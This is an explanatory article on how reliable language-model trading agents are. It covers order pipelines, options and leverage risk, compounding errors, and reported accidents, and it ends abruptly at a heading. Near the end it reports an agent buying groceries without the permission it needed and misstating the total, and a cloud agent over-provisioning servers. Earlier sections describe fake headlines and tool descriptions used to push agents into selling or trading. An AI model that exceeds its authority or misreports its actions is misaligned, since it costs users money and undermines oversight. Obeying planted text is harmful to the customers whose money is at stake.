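# How reliable language-model agents are in financial markets: small errors, total failures and the tests that tell them apart

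## What a trading agent does between reading the news and placing an order

A trading agent is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, connected to financial data and tools so that it can decide on trades and, in many setups, place the orders itself. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, holds the standing prompts, fetches data, stores memory, runs checks and sends orders to a broker. Banks and funds have traded by computer for decades, but their programs mostly follow rules that people wrote, while a trading agent can read an earnings report or a rumour, consider it alongside an instruction in plain English, and act.

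This makes a trading agent harder to supervise. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, lists three assumptions behind the oversight of older trading programs: the logic behind each decision is written down; the program's state is just the firm's book of positions, which staff reconcile every day; and an approved version does the same thing again when given the same inputs. Language-model agents break all three assumptions. Their stated reasons can differ from whatever produced the trade, they carry beliefs in memory from one session to the next, and they do not reliably repeat a decision on the same inputs.

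Trading agents' mistakes range from overspending by two dollars to losing a whole account. Following a single order shows where such mistakes can occur.

### One order, from instruction to memory

Suppose a customer puts $10,000 into a separate account and types an instruction to buy $2,000 of stock in Halden Foods (an invented company) if its quarterly earnings are better than analysts expected, and to sell the stock if it drops 5 percent. The selling condition is ambiguous. The drop could sensibly be measured from the purchase price, the previous day's close or the highest price since the purchase, and these readings lead to different orders.

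On the morning of the results, the harness retrieves the headline, the earnings figure, the analysts' forecast, the current share price ($40.00) and the account balance. Any of these can be out of date, wrong or planted. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash) a stock position to manage, and all three sold all of it after one fake headline. The models also sold everything after reading a false press release from 2000 that cost the company Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes.

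The harness then assembles the prompt, a single long text containing the customer's instruction, the standing rules, the fresh data, notes from memory and a description of each tool the model may use. The model's only information about today's account is what this text contains. If the harness leaves out the line recording that an order for the same stock is already waiting, the model can reason correctly and still buy twice. Outsiders can also get text into the prompt. Most brokers' agents connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model call outside software and puts tool descriptions and results directly into the prompt. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a separate paper about agents that trade options, treats that channel as one of the main routes for an attack.

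The model then decides to buy 50 shares because Halden earned $1.12 a share against a forecast of $1.05. Many published designs divide this decision among several agents with job titles (analyst, researcher, manager, trader) that pass text to one another. The typical error at this step is a misreading or an arithmetic mistake, such as comparing the forecast with last year's earnings. When several agents share the decision, the trader may receive the analyst's conclusion without the figures needed to spot the error.

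To place an order, the model has to make a tool call, a structured request with fields for the account, the stock, the side (buy or sell), the quantity and the type of order. The model can make the correct decision and still fill in a field incorrectly. For example, if the quantity field counts shares and the model enters 2,000, meaning dollars, it orders $80,000 of a stock priced at $40.

Next, software may check the order against the cash in the account and limits the customer has set. Some brokers' servers also offer a dry run, which tests an order without sending it, and some setups wait for the customer to confirm. A cash check should reject an $80,000 order in a $10,000 account that cannot borrow, but it would allow a $4,000 order when the customer wanted $2,000. Wang and Saxena report that at the broker tastytrade, the same agent requests the dry run and redeems the resulting token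 within 60 seconds, so the step confirms only that the agent's two calls agree.

The Halden order passes because 50 shares at $40.00 come to exactly $2,000. The broker sends it to an exchange or to a trading firm that fills retail orders. Messages can get lost at this stage, and if the harness receives no reply and resends the order, it may buy a second 50 shares.

The completed purchase is called the fill. Here 30 shares trade at $40.02 and 20 at $40.07, an average of $40.04. The gap between the price the agent expected and the price it got is slippage, in this case 4 cents a share. Traders usually measure slippage in basis points (hundredths of one percent), and 4 cents on $40 is 10 basis points. The customer has spent $2,002, which is $2 more than the instruction allowed but probably too little for them to mind. A worse mistake at this stage is to treat a sent order as filled. If only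 the first 30 shares had traded, an agent that assumed it had bought all 50 might later try to sell 20 shares it did not own.

Last, the harness writes a note to memory that the agent bought 50 shares of Halden at $40.04 because earnings beat the forecast. Tomorrow the model will read that note as fact, so a false entry can shape every later order. Ren and colleagues illustrate this with an invented trade in the chipmaker Nvidia. An agent reads an altered headline about an analyst's upgrade and notes in its memory that the company's prospects are good. Over the next few days it relies on that note for two purchases, of 2,000 shares and then 1,000. When the position loses money, reviewers find that the agent's records show 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement, which is authoritative, shows 2,800.

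The agent still has to carry out the customer's instruction to sell after a 5 percent drop. Measured from the purchase price, this is a stop-loss, an order to sell once the price falls to a set level, here $38.04. It limits the planned loss to $100, but the actual loss can be larger. If bad news arrives overnight and the stock opens at $35, the shares sell near $35 and the loss is about $252. A stop-loss order placed with the broker works while the model is idle, but if the agent only writes "sell below $38.04" in its notes, nothing happens until the harness next runs the model.

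### Borrowed money and tests without money

The Halden purchase used only the customer's own cash. Leverage is the size of a position divided by the money that backs it, so $1,000 backing a $10,000 position gives a leverage of 10. At that level, a 1 percent fall in the price costs $100, a tenth of the backing, and a 10 percent fall would take all of it. The broker or exchange closes the position by force, which is called liquidation, when losses have used up nearly all the backing. That happens after a fall of perhaps 9.5 percent and leaves the customer about $50. The customer then gains nothing if the price recovers an hour later.

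Leverage of ten is realistic. In September 2026 the brokerage Robinhood announced perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a price and never expire. According to *睡着觉也能炒股？*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, they allow leverage of up to 10 on bitcoin and ether and up to 3 on six other cryptocurrencies. The introductory fee is one basis point per trade, or $1 on a $10,000 position. An agent that made 100 such trades in a day would pay $100, again a tenth of the $1,000 behind the position.

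People usually test an agent without real money first. In paper trading, the agent gets, say, $10,000 of pretend money and trades at real current prices. A simple version would record the Halden purchase at the quoted $40.00 and miss the $2 of slippage. A backtest runs the strategy on past data instead. It might start with $10,000 in January 2024, step through the year's roughly 250 trading days and end with $11,200, a return of 12 percent.

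That 12 percent means little if the test contained look-ahead, the use of information that was not yet available on the date of the decision. Misdated data can cause this, as when an agent "buys" on 3 March because of earnings published on 5 March. Even with correct dates, a language model trained after the test period may have learned what happened from its training data. Ren and colleagues describe a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when given companies' earnings calls from 2019, and telling it to ignore later knowledge did not help. In HindsightBench, an audit that shows, hides or shifts the date on monthly economic data, the date triggered hindsight in all six 2026-generation models tested. *Profit Mirage*, another study in the survey, found that trading agents' Sharpe ratios (a standard measure of return for the risk taken) were 51 to 62 percent lower after the end of their models'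 training data than before it. A backtest over years covered by a model's training data is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will perform next year.

### Researching, proposing and trading alone

The cost of an error depends on the agent's job. An agent that researches for a person produces text, so if it misstates Halden's earnings, money is lost only when somebody believes the figure and trades on it.

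An agent that proposes trades fills in the whole order and waits for approval. This protects well against mistakes that a person can see, such as an order for $80,000 of stock when they asked for $2,000. It protects less well when the case for the trade rests on numbers that the person cannot check. Wang and Saxena give the example of an options agent reporting that "IV rank is at the 80th percentile". IV is implied volatility, the size of future price swings that an option's price implies. A price chart can't confirm or refute the agent's claim, so a person who approves the trade is relying on the agent's word.

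When an agent trades alone, nobody sees the order until the agent has sent it. Robinhood warned in its launch notice that AI-driven strategies "may be difficult to monitor or stop in real time", and it left customers responsible for reviewing what their agents do. Of the 26 options-trading systems that Wang and Saxena scored, including eight brokers' interfaces, 17 can execute trades without any required human step.

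Whether an agent only proposes trades or also places them on its own often depends on a setting. The agents built into Robinhood's app need the customer's approval for each trade by default, but the customer can turn this requirement off at any time (PYMNTS, *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off*, 2026). One reason to turn it off is that customers can't approve trades while they sleep, and Robinhood advertises a forthcoming feature, Loops, that can run a strategy overnight.

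### How far deployment had gone by late 2026

Robinhood is the best-documented case. On 27 May 2026, it began a beta test that let customers connect their own AI agents to its platform through MCP (Robinhood, 2026). Each agent could trade only stocks and use only the money in a separate account. Robinhood later added options trading. Within weeks of the launch, *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood* (Mazzilli) reported that customers were using agents for everything from research to trading. By 29 September, Robinhood (2026) counted more than 150,000 customers with agentic accounts, and agents were using its tools almost 30 million times a day.

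Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, wrote that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day, but Robinhood's announcement counts uses of its tools, including price lookups. Spread over 150,000 accounts, that is about 200 uses a day each, which looks much more like checking quotes than placing orders.

The same announcement introduced the built-in agents, which need no technical skill. Roberts described them as reaching all of the company's roughly 29 million customers that week, but Robinhood said "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers". They were live by the earnings call of 27 October. In a Chinese transcript of that call, 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), the chief executive, Vlad Tenev, says customers held more than $250 million in agentic accounts. The transcript is unreliable on some other numbers (it puts subscribers to the company's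 Gold plan at 5 million in one place and just over 4 million in another), so this figure may also be wrong. If it is right, the average account held around $1,700, or less if the number of accounts had grown since September. The total would be about 0.06% of the nearly $400 billion on the platform. Many people have opened an account for an agent, but most seem to be trying it with modest sums.

Roberts names eToro, Public and Coinbase as other firms that let customers connect agents, and Wang and Saxena cite a September 2026 StockBrokers.com review in which 7 of 14 brokers ran their own agent servers. Independent developers are building agents too, though the number of projects overstates their use. Wang and Saxena found 215 public code repositories for options agents, 198 of them created in 2026. But 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single hackathon, and 161 had no stars, which GitHub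 users give to projects they like.

Customers who connect their own agents choose the model. In the demonstration Roberts saw, Robinhood's built-in version offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Luna, the lower-end option, is free until the end of the year, so many newcomers will probably use it for their first automated trades.

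## Why a nearly correct order can lose everything

We can measure how wrong an order is by the number and size of its errors, or by the harm they cause. A near-miss is an output that is correct in most respects and wrong in one or a few. An operational failure is an output or action that nobody can use, or that causes serious loss, however much of it was correct. Many near-misses are harmless, like the $2 overspent on Halden Foods, but some are operational failures.

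In *RiskReason*, Yousefi, Gharegozlou and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 205 invented problems in financial risk management. On one problem, the small finance model DianJin-R1-7B got 24 of 25 answer fields right, but it said the company could pay out $2.4 million when the limit was $0.4 million. DianJin solved only 14 of the 205 problems, but stronger models make similar mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which solved 164, correctly calculated a 23.62 percent chance of default under stress. It then compared the unstressed figure, 13.39 percent, with the 15 percent alarm threshold and reported no breach.

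Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the best score, 185 of 205. One of its failed answers had sound cash flows but the wrong signs and percentage formats. GPT-6 Luna underestimated a loan exposure but still made the right decision, to escalate the case. Yousefi and colleagues picked these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how common each kind of error is.

| | Little or no harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
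| **Close to correct** | The agent spends $2,002 on Halden shares instead of $2,000. | An answer with 24 of 25 fields right permits a payout $2 million too large. |
| **Far from correct** | An order has the company's name in the quantity field, no account number and an order type that doesn't exist. The broker's software rejects it, and it costs nothing. | The agent confuses Halden with another company, reads the wrong earnings report and puts the whole account into the wrong stock. |

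An accuracy score doesn't measure how close a wrong answer was to the right one or how much harm it did. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that it counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as one failure each. They measure how often an agent breaks a rule separately from how bad the breaches are. They also keep safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Suppose a trading account starts with $10,000, grows 1 percent a day for 99 days to about $26,800, and loses everything on the hundredth. Its average daily return is −0.01 percent, which looks like breaking even.

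*Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, a study of AI buyers choosing between two simulated sellers, relates the two quantities. If A is the share of decisions that are right, then:

average loss per decision = (1 − A) × average loss per wrong decision

A more accurate agent can still lose more money, so accuracy alone doesn't show which of two agents will lose less. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time and loses $20 on each mistake loses an average of $2 per decision. One that is right 99 percent of the time but loses $1,000 on each mistake loses an average of $10. The more accurate agent doesn't always lose more. In the simulation in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), buyers with a calculator were more accurate and also lost less.

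The same mistake can do different amounts of harm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a misread date, which is a modest problem in a search index but a legal one if it sets a filing deadline.

### One missing option

An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price, according to the *Investor Bulletin* from the SEC, the US securities regulator. A call is a right to buy and a put is a right to sell. Someone who owns a put on a stock at $100 can sell the stock for $100 until the option expires, even if the market price has dropped to $90. If the owner does so, the put's seller must pay $100 for shares worth $90. Traders quote option prices per share, but a standard US contract covers 100 shares, so the *Primer* from OCC, the clearing house for US options, says to multiply the quoted price by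 100. The put seller's loss of $10 a share is therefore $1,000 per contract, less whatever the buyer paid for the put.

Wang and Saxena use this contract to show how one omission changes a trade. An agent expects a stock to stay above $100, so it sells a put at $100 and buys a put at $95. This is called a bull put spread, and it brings in a net $1.00 a share. If the stock stays above $100, both puts expire worthless and the customer keeps $100 per contract. If the stock collapses, the customer must buy at $100 but can sell at $95, so the loss can't exceed (100 − 95 − 1) × 100 = $400.

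Now suppose the agent leaves out the second put. Its forecast for the stock is the same, and the half of the order it placed is correct. But the customer can no longer sell at $95, so if the stock goes to zero, the loss is (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900.

| Stock price at expiry | Result with both puts | Result without the 95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $98 | −$100 | −$100 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
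| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

Few stocks go to zero before an option expires, but a fall to $80 is enough to make the loss almost five times what it should have been. The results are identical until the stock drops below $95.

In practice the faulty order would usually look better. The table follows Wang and Saxena in using an income of $1.00 a share in both columns, but an agent that doesn't buy the second put also doesn't pay for it. Fidelity's *Bull put spread*, which uses the same two strikes, prices the put sold at $3.20 and the put bought at $1.30. The customer collects $190 and can lose $310 with both puts, but collects $320 and can lose $9,680 with only the first. The faulty order does better than the correct one whenever the stock finishes above $93.70. In a larger example in Schwab's *Reducing Risk with a Credit Spread Options Strategy*,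 leaving out the protection brings in an extra $500 and raises the possible loss from $3,500 to $68,000. An agent that omits the second put would therefore look better in a few quiet months of testing. The same omission is even worse with calls, where the possible loss is unlimited because a stock price has no upper limit.

### Being right about the price and losing anyway

An agent can also lose money after placing every part of an order as intended and predicting the direction correctly. Suppose a stock trades at $100 shortly before its earnings announcement, and the agent buys a 30-day call with a strike price of $100. Traders expect the announcement to move the price, so options are expensive, and the call's price implies a volatility of 80 percent a year. Under the Black–Scholes formula, ignoring interest, the call costs about $9.13 a share, or $913 per contract.

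The announcement is good and the stock rises 5 percent, but implied volatility falls to 25 percent because the uncertainty that made the option expensive is gone. The call is now worth about $6.08 a share. The customer has lost roughly $305, a third of the stake, while someone who had bought the shares would have gained 5 percent. Wang and Saxena calculate that the trade would have made money only if the stock had risen by more than 8.7 percent.

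A bet that usually loses can also make money on average. *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) describes a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up, but angers the boss by betting on a fall. The forecast and the bet are consistent if, for example, the market has a 90 percent chance of rising 1 percent and a 10 percent chance of falling 20 percent. It will probably rise, but the average outcome is a loss of 1.1 percent. How often an agent predicts the direction correctly therefore shows little about whether its trades make money.

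### How far a price can fall before liquidation

With borrowed money, even a plain bet on a rising price can fail this way. An exchange requires the money behind a leveraged position to stay above a minimum, the maintenance margin, which is a fraction m of the position's current value. Take a long position, one that gains when the price rises, worth 1 at the start and backed by 1/L, where L is the leverage. If the price falls by a fraction d, the position is worth 1 − d and the backing shrinks to 1/L − d. Liquidation begins when the backing reaches the minimum:

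1/L − d = m(1 − d)

Solving for d gives:

d = (1/L − m)/(1 − m)

With m at 0.4 percent, a position at leverage 5 survives a fall of up to 19.7 percent, while one at leverage 20 survives a fall of only 4.6 percent. If m were zero, the formula would reduce to 1/L. *Autodeleveraging* (2025), a paper on how exchanges cut back winning positions when liquidations leave losses uncovered, calls this rule of thumb a common maxim.

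Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a cryptocurrency will end the day higher and uses $1,000 of a customer's money to bet on it. The price dips 5 percent at noon, then ends the day up 8 percent. At leverage 5, the customer makes $400. If the agent changes only the leverage, to 20, the exchange closes the position during the dip and about $76 of the $1,000 is left.

The real margin for error is often smaller. The 0.4 percent was a placeholder in the paper-trading software described by Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, says the software liquidated positions roughly twice as late as the real exchange, Hyperliquid, would have. Hyperliquid's *Liquidations* gives a price formula that reduces to the one above when a position has its own separate margin, but its values of m run from 1.25 percent to 16.7 percent. The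 exchange sets m for each asset at half the backing required at the highest leverage it allows. For an agent that uses this maximum leverage, the formula becomes d = 1/(2L − 1), about half what the rule of thumb gives.

| Leverage | Rule of thumb (1/L) | With m = 0.4% | On Hyperliquid, if this is the asset's maximum leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 19.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 5.3% |
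| 20 | 5% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 2.1% | 1.3% |

An agent tested on paper at leverage 20 could ride out a 4 percent dip that would end the same trade with real money.

### Small error rates over many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps without an error is p to the power n. At 99 percent per step, that chance is about 82 percent for 20 steps and 13 percent for 200. The average agentic account at Robinhood uses tools about 200 times a day, though probably few of those steps are orders.

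In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the formula to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of a perfect run drops to one half. At 99 percent accuracy per step the limit is 69 steps, and at 99.9 percent it is 693. They state that this assumes each step has the same accuracy, independent of the others, and that the agent never corrects itself, but neither assumption is safe.

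One reason is that an error can lead to more errors. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as the words came in. When the researchers put wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse, even in very large models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, so the problem is probably less serious for today's trading agents, most of which run on reasoning models.

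Reasoning helps less when the mistake is in the data. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) describes agents that save a faulty table or a wrong assumption early on and reuse it as if it were correct, so their results are consistent but wrong. The agent in the Nvidia example, whose records showed 200 shares too many, could reason flawlessly every morning and still place the wrong orders, because that one error carries into every step that uses the share count.

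Dependence can also make long tasks more reliable than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked jobs in simulated business software. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9 percent of the single jobs, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35 percent of the 20-job chains, but it completed 72.7 percent. Part of the gap is an artefact of the grading, which skips many of a chain's intermediate steps. The rest probably arises because a model that can handle the early jobs in a system can usually handle the later ones.

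Difficulty also varies between tasks. Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a task, like the decay of a radioactive atom. Ord dropped this idea in 2026, when later analyses seemed to show the risk falling as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that such data can't show whether the risk falls within a task. If half of an agent's tasks carry a 5 percent risk of failure at each step and half carry 0.1 percent, about 8 percent of the hard tasks and 95 percent of the easy ones are still on track after 50 steps. The overall failure rate per step falls because most of the hard tasks have already failed, even though the risk within each task stays constant. Zhao also ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that doubling the number of steps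 requested made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

So 13 percent is a rough estimate of how often an agent would complete 200 steps without an error, and the true figure could be well above or below it. If tasks are hardest on days of sharp price moves, a trading agent's errors will cluster on those days, when they cost the most.

### What turns a near-miss into an operational failure

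The missing put was dangerous because of the shape of the payoff, and the mistyped leverage was dangerous because a small fall in price was enough to close the position. A mistake is also more likely to become a serious loss if nothing checks the order first or no one can reverse it afterwards.

If an agent buys 100 Halden shares instead of 50, the customer can sell the extra 50. If somebody notices soon, that costs about $4 at 10 basis points of slippage each way, plus or minus any change in the price. But nobody can undo a liquidation when the price recovers, or revive an expired option. Blockchain transfers are usually final as well, which is why an agent's mistaken token transfer in February 2026 was so serious. Wan and colleagues show how much extra attempts help. Given five attempts at each task, their 19 models succeeded at least once on 85 to 92 percent of tasks, but all five times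 on only 42 to 86 percent. A developer can discard the failed attempts, but when an agent places live orders, the customer bears the result of every one.

A check before the order goes out can prevent the loss. Wang and Saxena found that Alpaca's brokerage rejects uncovered options, so it would reject the order with the missing put and the customer would lose nothing. At tastytrade, the order can go through if the account has the necessary permission. Even a ban on uncovered options can allow large losses, because a sold put counts as covered when the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. Robinhood's order tool allows such puts, so a customer with $10,000 in cash could still lose $9,900.

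The check also has to measure the right thing. A limit on order size would pass the order with the missing put, since one option is a smaller order than two and brings in more money. A limit on the largest possible loss would stop it. Format checks, the most common protection in ordinary software, remove badly malformed orders, but the wrong orders that get past them are well formed and look right. Some of these are silent failures, wrong results that raise no error and look as convincing as correct ones.

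Rejecting a garbled order is harmless only when doing nothing is safe. If the broker rejects an order to buy Halden, the customer misses a purchase, but if it rejects a stop-loss, the customer goes on holding a falling stock without protection, and the same kind of formatting error becomes expensive.

### A sound analysis that arrives late

Suppose the customer owns 50 Halden shares at $40 and needs to know by the 4 p.m. close whether to sell before that evening's results. The agent correctly concludes that the customer should sell, but delivers its analysis at 4:10. The stock opens at $35 the next day and the customer is down $250. The near-miss is hard to spot because every sentence of the analysis was right.

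It makes sense to treat the delivery time as one of the things the agent had to get right. By that standard, the analysis was only ten minutes late but useless for its purpose, so it was an operational failure. The same delay would not matter to a customer deciding whether to hold Halden for ten years. The effect of a delay also depends on the payoff. Wang and Saxena note that a prediction about a stock can still pay off if it comes true slowly, but an option has an expiry date, and a correct prediction that comes true a day after expiry is worth nothing.

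In a similar case in *RiskReason*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached its output limit of 16,384 tokens on one problem and the answer broke off. Yousefi and colleagues recorded this as a failure but not as a calculation error. Although a customer waiting for the answer wouldn't care about the difference, a developer should, because a higher limit might fix a truncated answer but would not fix bad reasoning. Knowing how far an answer was from being right helps in deciding what to repair, even when that distance is a poor guide to harm.

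Luck makes harm harder to define, because a mistake can make money. If Halden had opened at $44, the late analysis would have left the customer $200 better off, and leaving out the second put earns extra money in most months. Since the same mistake can lose money one month and make it the next, it makes more sense to measure harm by the loss the mistake exposed the customer to, given what anyone could have known at the time. By that standard, the order without its second put is an operational failure as soon as it fills, even if the stock never falls.

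## Reported accidents: what happened and what they can show

On 22 February 2026, a three-day-old trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 worth of a cryptocurrency but instead sent its entire holding, about 52 million tokens. This accident has the most detailed public record of any of its kind, mainly because the developer, an OpenAI employee named Nik Pash, described it at length in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, published under the name pashpashpash.

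Pash ran the agent on OpenClaw, a harness for personal agents, and doesn't name the language model behind it. The agent had an account on X and a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, its goal was to turn this into $1 million. Strangers soon created a token named LOBSTAR after the agent and sent 5 percent of the supply to its wallet. When people on X begged for money, the agent would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send them the tokens and post something mocking.

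The accident then unfolded as follows:

1. The agent made a tool call with a name longer than the 200 characters that the model's provider allowed. The faulty call stayed in the transcript, so the provider rejected every later request before the model saw it.
2. When a conversation grows too long, OpenClaw normally prompts the agent to save important facts to disk and then summarises the older messages. This conversation crashed before it reached that length, so the agent saved nothing. Pash tried to trigger the summary by hand, but that needs a working call to the model.
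3. Pash started a new session. The agent's files on disk survived, including its personality and notes. Its knowledge of the 52 million tokens did not, because it had never written that down.
4. Pash told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. It picked up the habit of giving tokens to beggars, but not the fact that it already owned a large number of them.
5. A user asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR to send.
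6. It checked its balance after the purchase instead of before, saw 52 million tokens, took them all for the ones it had just bought, and sent everything.

It is unclear whether the agent had access to the balance after the crash. Pash writes that the balance existed only in the crashed session, but also that the agent read transcripts of its old conversations. If those transcripts included earlier balance checks, the agent had the information but missed it.

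### A lost memory or a misplaced decimal

The crypto news site ForkLog also reported a simpler explanation. An X user called Branch suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from the software. In the headline of *AI Trading Agent Accidentally Sends Entire $441,780 Memecoin Stack to X User*, Le (2026) blamed a decimal error. Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, gave both explanations and the exact amount sent, 52,439,283 tokens.

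The amount sent was the whole holding, which favours Pash's explanation. For a misplaced decimal point to empty the wallet exactly, the intended gift would have had to be, by coincidence, one thousandth of the balance. Someone seems to have produced the figure of 52,439 afterwards by dividing the amount sent by a thousand. It seemed plausible because $300 would have bought between 36,000 and 63,000 tokens at the reported prices, which is about a thousandth of the holding.

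A misread number may also have contributed. The agent should have noticed that $300 can't buy 52 million tokens at those prices, but if it read the balance as 52,439, the amount would have looked about right. It would still have had to forget its older tokens to treat the whole balance as a new purchase, so the decimal error could only have added to the memory failure. The agent's logs from that session might show whether it misread the balance.

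*AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes the accident to a misread request. This explanation fits the evidence poorly because, although the agent posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", the purchase of about $300 matches the request for 4 SOL.

Some traders suspected a publicity stunt, SolanaFloor reported. Pash, the developer, had something to gain, since the agent's wallet earned fees whenever people traded the token. The blockchain records the transfer but not the reason for it, so the explanation depends on Pash's word. It is more believable because it is unflattering and involves a specific software bug that other people can look for.

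### What the tokens were worth

Reports put the loss at anywhere from $250,000 to $450,000, but the recipient sold the tokens within about 15 minutes for roughly $40,000.

| Value of the 52.4 million tokens | Price per token | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | 0.48 cents | The agent's own post after the transfer |
| $441,000 | 0.84 cents | SolanaFloor's value at the time of the transfer |
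| $450,000 | 0.86 cents | Pash's rounded figure |
| $40,000 | 0.08 cents | What the recipient reportedly got |
| $550,000 | 1.05 cents | SolanaFloor's value after the price recovered |

The high figures multiply the number of tokens by a quoted price. That price comes from recent trades, most of them far smaller than a sale of 5 percent of all the tokens in existence. Few buyers were waiting, so the recipient's own sale pushed the price down, and the tokens sold for an average of less than a tenth of the quoted 0.84 cents. This effect, slippage, cost the Halden customer 10 basis points, but here it cost about 90 percent. Timing may explain some of the disagreement among the high figures. ForkLog gives $250,000 for the transfer and $440,000 for the value after the rebound, while SolanaFloor gives $441,000 for the transfer itself.

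The harm is better measured starting from $40,000 than from $441,000, because nobody could have sold the whole holding quickly for the higher amount. A patient seller might have got more than $40,000. The mistake happened to make money, since Pash had paid nothing for the tokens and the attention brought in so many trading fees that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day.

### The one wrong assumption

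Most of the agent's steps were correct. It bought the right token, spent about the right amount and made a technically valid transfer to the address it had been given. Giving money to a stranger with a story about a lobster was unwise, but consistent with Pash's instruction to have fun. The costly mistake was to treat its token balance after the purchase as the amount it had just bought.

Several simple checks would have caught this. The agent could have subtracted the balance before the purchase from the balance after it, or read the number of tokens from the record of the purchase. Software outside the model could have refused any transfer worth more than, say, $500, even if the agent was wrong about what its wallet held. Chloe reports that some developers let agents make small transfers alone but require extra signatures or a delay for large ones. Fixing the 200-character bug would have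 prevented this crash, but another crash could have erased the same information.

Customers of ordinary brokers have some protection against a transfer like this. Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* describes a study of brokers' agent launches, none of which let an agent withdraw or move a client's money. The same wrong assumption could still produce a bad order. Suppose a customer already owns 1,000 Halden shares, and an agent buys 50 more and later decides to sell those 50. If it mistakes the total balance for the number of shares it bought, it sells all 1,050.

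### Other accidents with real money

Excluding thefts and break-ins, few accidents involving language-model agents and real money have good sources, and the better-documented ones mostly happened outside financial markets. They are still useful because the losses happened in different ways.

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes how a columnist asked Operator, an early web-browsing agent from OpenAI, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The columnist had logged it in to grocery services that stored a credit card. Operator bought a $13.19 carton without asking, and fees and a tip brought the total to $31.43, which it then misreported as $19.68. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase and admitted that this safeguard had failed. Operator didn't have permission to buy the eggs, whereas Lobstar Wilde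 had permission to give tokens away but got the quantity wrong.

The same columnist caught an Operator error before acting on it, so it cost nothing. Operator dropped a minus sign and announced an internet plan for $13 a month, when the page offered one for $13 less than the current $68. The columnist found $13 suspiciously low and asked for the full price, and Operator then gave the correct total.

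An agent assigned to scan a range of internet addresses ran up a larger bill. It decided that the job needed five powerful rented servers, then repeatedly reapplied its setup instructions and created duplicates. InfoQ (2026) reports that the operator found out a day later, when Amazon's cloud service charged a card $6,531.30. Users discussing the case estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the work. Amazon later cut the bill to $1,894. Its spending alerts had been little help because they rely on billing data that can be up to 24 hours old. A trading agent makes much the same mistake if it resends an order because the reply was lost, and a loss limit based on yesterday's balance could likewise react too late.

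Anthropic let a version of Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claude lost money over time and that employees talked it into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Its net worth fell most steeply when it bought a lot of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid, according to a passage of Anthropic's first report quoted by the programmer Willison. The experiment was partly meant to expose the agent to mischievous customers, so it is better evidence of how people can talk an agent into bad prices than of how such a shop would normally perform.

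The Moonwell case of February 2026 is harder to classify because no agent was holding or trading money. Moonwell is a lending service on the blockchain, and a faulty price feed valued a token called cbETH at $1.12 when its market price was around $2,200. The error forced liquidations and left Moonwell with about $1.8 million in bad debt. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a code change that a Moonwell contributor wrote with Claude Opus 4.6. People could have caught the mistake before the code went live. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later said senior developers could have made the same error. An earlier pricing error had cost Moonwell almost $3.7 million in November 2025, so weak checking at Moonwell probably explains at least as much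 as the use of Claude does.

Other stories have too little evidence to count. ForkLog repeats a claim that an agent given a portfolio and told to make $1 million ran 25 strategies, wrote over 3,000 reports and lost everything. It gives no source, dates or trading records.

### Knight Capital in 2012

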